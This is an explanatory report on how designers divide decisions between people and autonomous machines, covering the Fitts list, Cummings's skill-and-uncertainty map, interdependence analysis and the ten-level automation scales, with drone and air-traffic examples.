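# Human judgement in autonomous systems and what research on levels of automation has settled

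## The question and the terms it needs

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task for some time without a person directing each step. Examples include autopilots, self-driving cars, military drones and software agents. Whoever builds one has to decide which choices to leave to people and which to the machine. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this function allocation. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014), Mary Cummings, who directed the Humans and Autonomy Laboratory at Duke University, described the problem as where, when and how much humans and automation should each take part in making decisions. She wrote that there had been little progress on it in the more than 60 years since people first recognised it.

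Cummings's count of years fits the report she turns to next, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951), which set out a research programme for the American board that was planning a new air-traffic system. It does not fit NASA, which she credited with recognising the problem and illustrated with pictures from the Apollo programme, because NASA dates only from 1958. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) also starts the history with the 1951 report and its list of what people and machines each do better, now known as the Fitts list. The first scale with ten levels of automation, running from a person who decides everything to a computer that does, appeared in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study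 of the remote control of undersea vehicles. In 2026, research on dividing work between people and machines is 75 years old, and the ten-level scale is 48.

As early as 1951, Fitts and colleagues described four kinds of traffic system: fully automatic, automatic with human monitors, semi-automatic with people performing certain critical functions, and one in which people keep primary control, helped by better displays and computers. They offered these as illustrations and did not claim that all of them were feasible or desirable. A company planning a drone fleet today could start from much the same options.

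Engineers' expectations are part of the difficulty. Cummings writes that most have little or no training in how people interact with complex systems, and that they look for clear, preferably numerical, criteria for deciding what to do. They generally favour automating as much as possible, and many control engineers see the operator as a disturbance to design out. Others reluctantly keep a person in the system because a regulator requires one or because a rare event, such as a reactor fault, may need human intervention. In both cases, nobody really designs the person's job, which consists of whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

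### Two ways to build in human judgement

In this report, human judgement means deciding what to do when rules and data do not determine the answer, and being accountable for the decision. Fitts and colleagues wrote that a system needs people to make judgements to the degree that its designers fail to reduce operations to logical, preset procedures. Their example was an air-traffic controller who faces an emergency unlike any he has seen and draws on cases that resemble it. They added that nobody had yet built this ability into a machine, and in 2014 Cummings still considered true expertise beyond computers "for now". Both remarks describe the machines of their day. The definition does not depend on them, because however capable a machine is, a case can fall outside the rules and someone can owe an explanation for what happened.

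A designer can include human judgement in a system by having a person decide, approve or supervise while it runs (judgement in operation), or by fixing the judgement beforehand as a rule, a limit or a set of preferences that a model has learned from people (judgement by design). "Implementing" human decision-making can mean either. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons that compared the two. The delegation argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each recommended strike exercises little judgement, while "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation".

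Suppose a delivery drone's battery runs low above a crowded park. One manufacturer requires a remote operator's approval before its drone lands in a crowd. Another programs its drone never to land in one. The two drones behave alike on most days but fail in different ways.

A drone that asks an operator to approve each landing depends on a person who may be watching a dozen other flights, may have lost the radio link, or may have approved so many landings that she approves this one without looking. A drone that follows a preset rule doesn't need an operator's attention, but it also applies the rule to cases its programmers didn't anticipate. For example, if people in a park clear a space for it but the software still registers a crowd, the drone may fly on until its battery runs out above a road. After an accident, investigators would ask what the first drone's operator saw and how long she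 had to decide, whereas for the second drone they would examine why someone chose the rule, perhaps years earlier.

The remedies differ too, because better alerts and fewer flights per operator don't correct a bad rule, and even extensive software testing doesn't show whether an operator will be paying attention.

Firlej and Taeihagh make a similar distinction in American policy on weapons and vehicles. They use "direct control" for a person's ability to steer or override a system, and "indirect control", or "control by design", for what designers decide beforehand. Direct control needs guidance on when a person should override the machine. Indirect control depends on trust, by which they mean mainly whether the system is reliable and predictable. Their indirect control is broader than judgement by design because it includes testing and certification as well as value choices, such as what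 a car should do when a crash is unavoidable.

Real systems usually mix the two. Even the drone that consults a person needs a programmed response in case no reply comes, whether to hover, turn back or land anyway. Similarly, under the 2012 US directive on autonomy in weapons, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time its operators intended should either break off or seek further human input before continuing. A person may then make the decision, but the designer chooses in advance when the system will consult them.

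### Automation, autonomy and supervisory control

Automation means having a machine do a task, or part of one, that a person would otherwise do. Autonomy is harder to define. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, the literature often uses "automatic" for simple mechanical responses to the environment, "automated" for more complex systems that follow rules, and "autonomous" for machines with some ability to learn. They add that many machines fall between these categories, and that there is little agreement on what autonomy means in a weapon or a vehicle.

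Other definitions leave learning out. The 2012 directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without human intervention. The British government's 2023 white paper on AI, which Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Humanwashing*, ties autonomy to making decisions without a person's express intent or ongoing control, and treats adaptivity as a separate feature.

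Cummings's example of autonomous mining trucks shows how much these definitions differ. The trucks shuttle day and night between pickup and drop-off points. Their driving is so predictable that engineers have to program some variation into their routes to keep them from wearing ruts that other vehicles struggle to cross. Nothing in her description requires the trucks to learn, so under the three-word scheme they are only automated, even though they drive themselves.

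A machine can also be more autonomous in some functions than in others. Firlej and Taeihagh point to precision-guided munitions, which move and trigger themselves but do not choose their targets, and to a Samsung sentry gun that finds targets with motion detectors but has no autonomy in moving, navigating or firing. Calling either weapon simply "autonomous" or "not autonomous" hides which functions it performs on its own.

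This report calls a system autonomous in a given task, for a given period, if it chooses among actions in that task without a person's input to each choice. The system need not learn, and a person may still be able to stop it. A thermostat barely qualifies, but the exact boundary matters little here.

Many autonomous systems work under supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and watches while a computer runs the process. With the undersea vehicles that Sheridan and Verplank studied, for example, an operator on a ship can move a robot arm on the seabed directly with a joystick, or she can tell the vehicle's computer to take a nut off a bolt and step in if something jams. In the second case, the computer does the fast sensing and correcting, so a communication delay between ship and seabed matters less. The operator plans, instructs, watches and occasionally intervenes.

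### In, on and out of the loop

The loop in these phrases was originally a literal one, in which sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to motors, and the sensors detect the result. Wilson and colleagues point to an early diagram of supervisory control in which an extra circuit runs from the machine's loop to a human operator, putting the operator "in the loop".

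Current usage describes who has to act. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only when a person commands or approves the action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself, but a person can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. The drone that asks before landing has its operator in the loop. If it announced the landing and went ahead unless she objected, she would be on the loop. With the drone that follows a fixed rule, she is out of the loop, although plenty of human judgement may have gone into the rule.

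The meanings of these labels vary. Firlej and Taeihagh use "in the loop" both for weapons that fire only on a human command and for constant physical control, as when someone drives a car. This report uses the term only in the sense of command or approval. They also show that a person on the loop may have very little control. In their example, a person frames the task for each of two weapons, which then choose their own targets. Nobody can override Weapon A after that, but a person has a very restricted time to veto Weapon B's attack. By definition, B has a human on the loop and A does not. But if the time runs out before the person can understand what B is attacking, the two weapons do not differ in practice.

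Wilson and colleagues object to the "in the loop" metaphor altogether. In everyday use, a person kept "in the loop" receives information and is not normally expected to act on it, whereas an operator in a control loop is there to change what happens. Blurring the two meanings makes it easy to advertise human oversight without disclosing how little the human does, which they call humanwashing, after greenwashing. They also argue that a loop is the wrong picture for decision-support software, because the outcome does not routinely flow back to the sources of the information.

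Their complaint about advertising is the more serious one. "In", "on" and "out of" the loop are still useful shorthand for who acts by default, even where there is no actual loop. But they leave out whether the person can see enough, soon enough, to affect the outcome.

In machine learning, people who correct a model's outputs to improve it are also said to be "in the loop". Wilson and colleagues accept that this process is a loop, but note that nobody designs such loops to provide oversight. Corrections that shape a model before it goes into service are judgement by design, despite the "in the loop" label.

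### What would count as an answer

An answer to Cummings's question would be a rule that designers could use, before building a system, to predict which arrangement of people and machines will perform best and leave someone able to answer for the outcome.

From the beginning of this research, Fitts and colleagues wanted proposed systems to be studied before their designs were frozen, to establish what features they should have. They also saw that designers would still need general principles, because time and cost make it impossible to settle every question by research. They did not claim to have a rule for the best division of labour, and wrote that determining it would first require much more specific information about human abilities and limitations.

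"Best" needs a measure, which can be hard to choose. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the 1951 report, wrote in its foreword that finding adequate criteria was in many ways the core of the problem. He named safety and efficiency as the basic requirements of a traffic-control system, but a more efficient system can be less safe. A drone that never waits for an operator may deliver more parcels in a year than one that does, and still be the worse design if its rule fails badly once.

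An operator can answer for a decision if she knew about the case, had time to think about it and had the power to change the result. The operator who approves strikes by reflex does not meet these conditions, even though she pressed the button herself. A designer can answer for a rule if she can say which cases she meant it to cover and why it settles them as it does. Having a name on a form is not enough for either of them. Wilson and colleagues similarly propose checking who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any meaningful effect.

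Existing advice tends to meet part of the test. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man Machine?* (2018), Cummings said that simple tasks can run fully automatically, with people stepping in only when a problem arises, but that humans must be in the loop when uncertainty is likely. A designer can use this advice before building anything, but it does not settle whether the person should approve actions or only be able to veto them, or how well she would do either. It also relies on the designer knowing in advance where the uncertainty will be, but the drone's programmers thought they had dealt with crowds.

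Cummings doubts that a complete answer exists. She calls function allocation "as much art as science" and holds that these systems are too complex ever to be solved exactly with a formula. If she is right, engineers will not get the numerical rules they would like. A more modest rule could still count as an answer if it ranked a few arrangements for a particular kind of task and came with evidence of how often the ranking holds.

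## Dividing work between people and machines

The oldest candidate for such a rule is a list of eleven statements in the 1951 air-traffic report by Fitts and colleagues. Six name things that people appeared to do better than the machines of the time, and five name things that machines appeared to do better. It later acquired the nickname MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". De Winter and Dodou reprint the original, which runs roughly as follows:

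| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part when needed | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
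| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Inductive reasoning means drawing a general conclusion from particular cases, as a controller does when several odd radar readings lead her to suspect a faulty station. Deductive reasoning means working out what must follow from given facts, such as the time at which two aircraft on known courses will meet. Fitts and colleagues wrote that computers were already faster and more accurate than human brains at deduction, but that nobody had managed to build a machine that could reason inductively.

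The entry on judgement comes with no explanation, but it seems to cover whatever designers have not managed to reduce to preset procedures. One later version of the list, a table that Cummings prints as "Fitts' list", compares people and machines on eight attributes, such as speed and memory, and judgement appears only as a word in the row on sensing.

### From a list to a procedure

Taken literally, the list implies that a designer should break the work into functions and assign each one to the person or machine that performs it better.

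Under the 1951 entries, the machine would hold the low-battery delivery drone's altitude and calculate how far it can still fly. The operator would look for a crowd in the camera image, since this involves recognising patterns, and decide whether to land. She would have nothing to do for most of the flight, then suddenly have to judge a landing she had not been following. Fitts and colleagues would have disliked this arrangement because they wanted operators to have active roles. They also warned that a controller cannot decide intelligently in an emergency unless he has understood the traffic for at least a short time beforehand.

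Price and Pulliam, in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, developed a fuller procedure for the control rooms of nuclear power plants. Designers first assign the obvious cases. A machine must take a function if regulations require it, if the environment is too hostile for people, or if the response has to be faster than a person can manage. A person must take it if it involves developing strategies, detecting patterns or trends, or giving meaning or value to events. Designers apply these tests to the whole system, then to its subsystems, and then to parts of subsystems.

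Price and Pulliam expected that a substantial share of the system's functions would still be unassigned, and that people, machines or some combination could reasonably perform them. The designers sort these functions by type and allocate them as well as they can, given cost and technical feasibility. They then check whether people can reliably perform the functions assigned to them, and whether the resulting job is coherent and acceptable to the person who will have it. If the allocation fails either check, they revise it. Once there is a mock-up or prototype, they can test the allocation on it.

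Price and Pulliam supply decision aids for the procedure, including some human performance data, but write that the decisions themselves "remain judgmental". They recommend a team with at least one human factors engineer and one control engineer, and they consider the written record of the team's reasons the most important benefit. Such a record would also help with accountability, because accident investigators could see why the designers gave a decision to the machine.

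In a study for the US Department of Defense, Price and Pulliam's company found no case in which designers had systematically allocated functions between people and machines across a whole system, although the department's regulations required allocation as a step in design. The company also found that most existing methods helped with perception and movement tasks but not with the cognitive tasks that matter most in nuclear and aerospace operations.

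### Comparison, missing data and changed work

Jordan, an early critic, accepted in 1963 that the facts in every version of the list were correct, but he objected to comparing people with machines at all. To compare them on a function, a designer has to describe the function in terms that fit both, such as speed or error rate. Once that description is exact enough, an engineer can in principle build a machine to meet it. Jordan concluded that to the extent that a person becomes comparable to a machine, "we do not really need him any more". He saw the two as complementary, since people are flexible, machines are consistent, and each lacks the other's strength.

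*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human engineering tried from the beginning to make people perform more reliably, like the machines to which it compared them. It identifies Fitts's main remedies as training, design and automation. People judged by the standards of machines will mostly seem inadequate.

Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that if we understood how a person performs a function, we could presumably build a device to do it as well or better, so failure to build one shows only our ignorance of psychology. De Winter and Dodou reply that the 1951 list avoids this paradox because it credits people with abilities, such as induction, that nobody can describe mechanically. This reply is weak because they note in the same article that machine learning has since brought inductive reasoning into computers. Each such advance moves an entry from the human column to the machine column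 but does not show how the person and the machine should work together.

Price's 1985 objection is more practical. Allocation methods assumed that designers could predict human performance from large amounts of data, calibrated to the conditions of a new design. He wrote that such data did not exist "and they probably never will". Jamieson and Skraaning quote this passage in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and conclude, more than 65 years after the Fitts list, that Price was right. They would also like more data, but cannot imagine their field finding the resources to collect it.

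Researchers have built more exact models, but these tend to be narrower. One that de Winter and Dodou discuss estimates a driver's workload from age, speed and road curvature, and uses the estimate to decide when the car displays messages. De Winter and Dodou doubt that the model's precise numbers would hold on a real road.

Price's objection is strongest for rare decisions. A drone company could compare people with software on thousands of ordinary landings, but it would have very few landings with a failing battery above a crowd that is moving aside. Comparison is feasible where similar judgements recur and the outcomes are later known, as in some medical and psychological predictions, and de Winter and Dodou cite research in which statistical prediction is competitive with human judgement. So "probably never" is too strong for judgement in general, but it fits the unusual cases for which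 designers most want to keep a person.

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that dividing work with a "who does what" list would fail even with perfect data. The method depends on the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one function while everything else stays the same. In their view, automation transforms the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. If software takes over landing the drone, the pilot no longer has to land it, but someone now has to watch the software, sort real warnings from false ones and work out what the software is doing when the drone circles a park. The designer's list included none of these jobs because they didn't exist before the automation. Dekker and Woods would therefore ask how to make people and automation work well together instead of who does what.

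Price and Pulliam had already seen signs of this in practice. They reported that operators and pilots repeatedly defeated their automated systems to take manual control. They also set out two requirements that a comparison of human and machine abilities does not produce. Operators need to stay aware of the system's state while the computer is in control, and the computer needs to be told when a person intervenes and what the intervention is meant to achieve.

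Someone still has to decide whether a person or a machine lands the drone. De Winter and Dodou complain that theories of complementarity are hard to test and don't say explicitly whether to automate a function. They cite Lintern, who argued that nobody who wants to work with engineers can abandon function allocation. Dekker and Woods are persuasive about what the Fitts list leaves out, but their goal of having people and machines "get along" does not yet specify a design.

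### The list as a rule of thumb

Defenders of the Fitts list usually say that critics have asked too much of it. Fitts and colleagues wrote that nobody could foresee what machines people would build, and they said only that many facts about human beings were relevant to dividing the work. They also recognised that cost, training and the maintenance of skills might matter. Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote the 1978 undersea study, later wrote that the list was never meant as gospel, though many engineers had treated it that way.

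De Winter and Dodou go further and defend the list as a scientific theory. They say it is meant to explain allocations that designers have already made, not to guide new ones. They argue that it does well on criteria such as plausibility, simplicity and fit with the facts. In aircraft, robots and cars, machines usually gather data and handle routine control, while people diagnose, plan and decide. A 1997 review found that practitioners still used the list or its variants more than any other allocation technique.

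This defence explains why the list is popular better than it justifies using it. If engineers automate whatever machines do best, a list of what machines do best will describe their choices, even if some of those choices were bad. A designer needs to know whether the resulting system works well, which can't be inferred from how others divided the work. Fitts himself was more critical of the list than its defenders are, and in 1962 he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

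The Fitts list of what people and machines each do better still has some value as a rule of thumb. A designer who followed it would not, for example, ask a person to hold a steady altitude for ten hours. The list is much less useful for judgement, which it includes without defining, along with a warning that machines may change.

### Cummings's map of skill and uncertainty

Cummings tried to keep the idea of relative strengths but make it depend on the situation. She took three kinds of behaviour described by the researcher Jens Rasmussen, added expertise as a fourth, and plotted all four against uncertainty. She defines uncertainty as being unable to determine a situation precisely, often because information is missing or poor.

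Cummings takes most of her examples from flying. Keeping an aircraft on its heading, altitude and airspeed is skill-based behaviour. The pilot sees a difference between the actual and intended state and corrects it, almost automatically after enough practice. Finding the right procedure in a manual when an engine light comes on is rule-based behaviour. Knowledge-based behaviour relies on a mental model of how things work. In 2009, for example, the captain of US Airways Flight 1549 quickly simulated his options in his head and chose to land on the Hudson River rather than at a nearby airport. In her view, expertise comes from using such knowledge under very different conditions, so a pilot who has handled many system failures is more of an expert than one who has flown the same number of hours without any.

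She considers skill-based tasks the best candidates for automation if the sensors are reliable. A computer will usually hold an aircraft steadier than a person can, because people take about half a second to respond to what they perceive and find it hard to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes. Rule-based tasks are possible candidates if the rules are well established and tested. For knowledge-based tasks, automation can organise and filter the data. Where a task needs expertise, she considers human reasoning superior but thinks a machine can help as a teammate.

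Uncertainty can change whether a machine should do a task that otherwise looks easy to automate. Driving consists largely of practised movements, but Cummings wrote that following a traffic officer's gestures was extremely difficult for a driverless car because computer vision handled uncertainty badly. Similarly, route-planning software can find the fastest road from the rules and the map but may not have information about an accident on it. The Fitts list does not distinguish between a task in ordinary conditions and the same task when information is missing.

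One of Cummings's own examples also exposes a weakness in her map. In 2009, ice disrupted the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, creating the kind of highly uncertain situation in which she favours people over machines. The crew could not cope, and the aircraft crashed. According to Cummings, they had not acquired the necessary knowledge or expertise. A designer who assigns a task to human expertise therefore has to consider whether the person on duty will have that expertise.

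She offers some evidence that people and machines do better together. In an experiment with one operator and several robots searching for targets, results were up to 50 percent better when the operator coached the automation than when the operator left it alone. She also cites a 2005 chess competition in which two novices with three computers beat both the Hydra chess computer and grandmasters who had one computer each. Both results depend on what the machines of the time could do, and neither is a test of the map. She argues for the map itself by saying it has been the most useful way to get engineering students to see the point. That is a good reason to teach it, but it doesn't show that systems designed with it perform better.

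Cummings judged both knowledge-based reasoning and true expertise to be beyond computers "for now", based on the software of 2014. In her view, IBM's Watson searched large databases and produced formulaic answers. Algorithms needed labels from people to learn patterns, and one that learned without labels recognised cats in pictures with 15.8 percent accuracy, a result others had reported as a breakthrough.

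Those reasons no longer hold. Large language models, which came into wide use after she wrote, can write software and solve mathematical problems without being given a procedure for the particular case. That would have counted as knowledge-based work on her map. It is harder to say whether they have expertise in her sense, which requires coping with unfamiliar conditions when information is missing. The captain over the Hudson could not check his choice before he landed, the way a mathematician can check a proof before anyone relies on it. A fair test would put people and software through the same unfamiliar failures and compare what they do.

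It is still useful for designers to consider uncertainty, even though they cannot rely on where she drew the boundary. The map also does not show who is responsible for a choice, however well a machine makes it.

### Designing for interdependence

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) is the most developed attempt to replace "who does what" with something engineers can use. It argues that allocating tasks leaves out coordination, and quotes the organisation theorists March, Simon and Guetzkow, who observed that if one takes the assignment problem literally, "problems of coordination are eliminated". But in real joint work, what one party does depends on what the other is doing.

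Their definitions start with capacity, which is all the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that someone or something needs to perform an activity competently alone. A robot that fetches a drink needs to know where the refrigerator is and how to open it, and it needs enough battery power to get back. If it lacks any of these, it is dependent. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that the parties use to manage these dependencies in joint activity. A dependency is hard if the activity cannot happen without help, and soft if help would only improve it.

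One relationship can create the need for another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to find a safe path, for example, then needs a way to control where the dog leads. Dekker and Woods describe the same effect when they argue that automation changes the work, but Johnson and colleagues make finding these new needs part of the design process.

Their tool for this is a table, and they call the method interdependence analysis. For each part of a task, the designer lists who can do it, who can support whoever does it, and what each must be able to observe, predict and direct. An emergency landing by the delivery drone might look like this:

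| Part of the landing | Who can do it | Who can support it | What they must observe, predict and direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find sites within range | The drone, from its map and battery | The operator, who may know that a field is closed | She sees the sites and the minutes left, and can rule a site out |
| Tell whether a site is clear | The operator, from the camera image; the drone, less reliably | Each can check the other | She sees where the drone has detected people, and can correct it |
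| Decide whether to land | The operator; the drone if the radio link fails | The drone, by showing its planned action | She knows how long she has and what happens if she stays silent, and can approve, refuse or choose another site |
| Touch down | The drone | The operator | She can predict its path and send it back up |

The people in the park clear a space for the drone, but its software still registers a crowd. Under the Fitts list, the designer would have to decide whether the operator or the drone is better at detecting crowds. Here both can do it, so the designer adds a way for the operator to see and correct the drone's mistake. Her correction depends on the radio link, and the table shows this new dependency before anyone builds the system.

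*Beyond Levels of Automation* (Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes forms of cooperation that help in reading such a table. If a person and a machine have complementary abilities, they can share a task. If their abilities are similar, they can either split it into subtasks or debate the best solution. Checking whether a site is clear suits debate, because the operator and the drone can both assess the site and one may be wrong. The classification doesn't settle who has authority if they still disagree, so the designer has to decide.

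Interdependence analysis is more useful for organising a design than for predicting performance. The drone's table shows that the operator could catch an error, but not how often she would. It also covers one landing at a time, so it doesn't show that she may be supervising a dozen other flights with no attention to spare. Each support role adds to her work, even if it looks helpful in its own row of the table.

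Johnson and colleagues call the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge an excellent evaluation of different approaches to designing human-machine systems. DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the competition to encourage the development of robots that can help after disasters, and 26 teams from eight countries competed in three tasks. The competition put complete systems under pressure, which a classroom exercise would not. But the teams also differed in their programmers, software and practice, so a team's placing is weak evidence of the effect of its design method.

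In a more direct test, two groups of designers would get the same robot and budget, but only one group would use the table. Comparable operators would then face failures that neither group of designers had seen. Even if the group with the table did better, forecasting how often the drone's operator would catch a mistake would still require the kind of performance data that Price thought would probably never exist.

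## Scales of decision authority

A drone's designer must decide in advance whose assessment prevails if the drone and its operator reach different conclusions about whether a landing site is clear. Scales of automation address this question. Cummings describes the best-known scale, which has ten levels, as dealing mainly with authority, such as who makes the final decision.

### Ten levels from the seabed

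The list comes from the 1978 undersea study at MIT. In the 1970s, divers were nearing the limit of safe working depth. Many undersea jobs were different each time, so fixed automation couldn't do them, and no robot could do them alone. The practical choice was a computer that took over part of an operator's work. Sheridan and Verplank examined how the operator's control changed with the degree of automation. Sheridan explained in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the levels were a reply to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

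The version that most people now quote comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In paraphrase, it runs:

| Level | What the computer does | What changes at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts | |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Options |
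| 4 | Suggests one option | Options |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Consent |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Information |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Information |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Information |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | |

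The 1978 list differs at the lower levels. In a paraphrase on a slide from GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, the computer suggests one option at level 3, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not perform. A system that suggests a single option is therefore at level 3 on this list and level 4 on the other, so a contract that specifies "level 3" needs to name the list.

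In the terms used earlier, a person is in the loop at levels 1 to 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 upwards, she is out of the loop unless she can still stop the machine or reverse what it has done.

### One air-traffic conflict at four levels

Suppose two airliners at the same altitude are on crossing courses and will pass dangerously close in six minutes. Software predicts the conflict and calculates that a 20-degree right turn by one airliner would keep them apart.

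At level 4, the software displays the turn as a suggestion. The controller checks it against the other traffic and, if she agrees, radios the instruction to the pilot. She can also choose a different turn. If she does nothing, both aircraft stay on course.

At level 5, the same suggestion appears with a button beside it. If she presses it, the software sends the instruction to the cockpit. Doing nothing still leaves both aircraft on course, but approving the turn is now much less work than finding a better one.

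At level 6, the software displays the turn, and the aircraft makes it unless the controller objects within a set time, say, 30 seconds. At level 7, the software sends the instruction and then notifies her. She doesn't decide on this turn, but she has to fit it into her plans for the other aircraft. If the turn is a bad one, she has to notice and correct it.

The largest change in authority comes between levels 5 and 6, when the system no longer needs the controller's approval to act and goes ahead unless the controller objects. On the scale, this is one step, the same as the move from level 2 to level 3, which only shortens a list of options.

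Time can matter more than the level, as with the weapon whose veto expires too soon. A controller at level 7 with five minutes left to reverse a bad turn can probably do more about it than a controller at level 6 with two seconds to object.

### Three choices in one number

Levels 2 to 4 differ in the options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 in whether the machine needs her consent or only allows her a veto, and levels 7 to 9 in what she learns afterwards. A designer has to make all three choices, but a single number records only one of them. For example, the conflict software could show three possible turns, mark one as preferred and send it unless the controller objects. Its options would be at level 3 and its veto at level 6. If it then told her only on request whether the pilot had complied, that part would be at level 8.

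According to *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), Sheridan and Verplank built the original list by combining five actions, each assigned to either the person or the computer: getting, selecting, starting, approving and telling.

Other researchers have separated some of these choices. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) describes a five-level scale that Endsley and Kiris published in 1995. Depending on the level, the person decides alone, decides with the system's suggestions, concurs with the system's decision, can only veto it, or does nothing. The scale keeps consent and veto but leaves out what the person learns afterwards. In 1987, Wiener had used one dimension for how much the computer controls and another for how much it monitors.

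Parasuraman and colleagues kept the ten levels but divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. In the air-traffic example, radar acquires the aircraft's positions, software predicts the conflict, a person or software chooses the turn, and either can send it to the pilot. Each stage can have its own level. This is an improvement because designers can fully automate the prediction and still leave the choice of turn to the controller.

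The ten levels fit the decision stage best. It is hard to say, for example, what a veto over a radar sweep would mean. Levels 5 and above also describe who carries out the action, so a designer who sets the decision stage at level 6 has largely settled the action stage too.

Ten levels at each of four stages give 10,000 possible profiles. Many make little sense, and even the sensible ones have no obvious order. For example, the levels in profiles (8, 8, 4, 1) and (4, 4, 6, 7) both add up to 21, but in the first the controller speaks every instruction herself, while in the second aircraft turn unless she objects.

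One profile is clearly more automated than another only if it is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. Two different profiles picked at random can be ranked this way only about 18 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, each is higher than the other at some stage, so calling one "more automated" requires a judgement about which stages matter most. Researchers later made such a judgement to pool experiments, as a later section explains.

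Jamieson and Skraaning see a different risk in creating separate scales for each stage or system function. Researchers may end up describing each unique arrangement instead of making general predictions that designers can use.

The ten levels also cover joint work poorly. An undersea operator can hand a robot arm over to the computer, but she can also guide the arm while the computer limits its force. No level describes the second case well, because both are acting at once. Cummings similarly notes that the list covers collaboration much less than it covers authority.

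### Endsley and Kaber's test of shared decisions

Mica Endsley and David Kaber built and tested a scale that lets the person and computer share functions. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) divides control into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and assigns each function to the person, the computer or both. The 1997 article appears to report the same experiment and describes the levels in detail. The person and computer share the monitoring at every level except the first, where the person does it, and the last, where the computer does.

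| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
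| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Again, a higher level doesn't always give the computer more of each task, since it generates the options alone at level 7 but shares that work with the human at level 8. But the table allows cleaner comparisons than the older scale, because levels 3, 5 and 7 differ only in who generates the options, and levels 5, 6 and 8 differ only in who selects one.

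Thirty university students worked with a simulation in which boxes of different sizes and colours moved at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. Students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and incurred penalties for letting them reach the deadline. Partly eliminated boxes earned nothing, and there were always too many boxes to eliminate, so students needed a strategy. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the automation had three simulated failures at random intervals, and each time the student had to work manually for a minute. In the other two, the simulation froze three times while the student answered questions about what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

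Automation helped most clearly when it carried out choices. Students handled considerably more boxes at levels 2 and 3 than under manual control, and more than at levels where the computer also helped with strategy. The benefit disappeared when the automation failed, and students then recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the choices themselves.

The experiment also counted the boxes that reached the deadline. This number was highest under manual control and fell as the level of automation rose. Levels 2 and 3 were therefore best for completing the most work, but not clearly best for missing the fewest boxes. A designer has to know which of these matters more before using the experiment to choose a level.

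Performance was significantly worse when the student and the computer shared the generation of options than when either did it alone. Kaber and Endsley suggest that helping to generate options on top of their other tasks may have overloaded the students. Sharing the selection of options made no significant difference compared with leaving it to either one. When the computer generated all the options, performance did not differ significantly between selection by the student and selection by the computer. Automating selection lowered the students' workload and improved their situation awareness, but it improved performance only slightly. The gain in awareness is surprising because supervisors of automation often lose awareness, as the next section describes.

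These results are evidence against treating a shared decision as a safe compromise between human and machine control. They are weaker evidence about human judgement, because the rewards and penalties were fixed, so choosing a good target was largely calculation and a person had little to add. With only thirty students and ten levels, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

The experiment also didn't test whether anyone would reject bad advice from automation that still seemed to be working, because the system returned control to the student for a minute when it failed. The air-traffic controller has to reject such advice when the software suggests a plausible turn into the path of a third aircraft.

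### How to choose a level

Parasuraman and colleagues describe their model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. For each type and level of automation under consideration, designers first assess the effects on people: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency (trusting the automation so much that one stops checking it) and loss of skill. They then consider the automation's reliability, the risks that follow from its decisions and actions, and how easily it fits into the rest of the system. Quantitative models can also inform the choice.

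Designers applying the procedure to the conflict software might begin with level 6 for the choice of turn. A countdown could reduce the controller's workload on a busy shift, but she might also stop checking the turns and gradually lose the ability to work them out. The designers would then ask how often the software picks a bad turn and how serious the consequences could be. If bad turns are rare but can cause a collision, they might go back to level 4. They might keep level 6 for a change that only saves fuel and that the controller can easily reverse.

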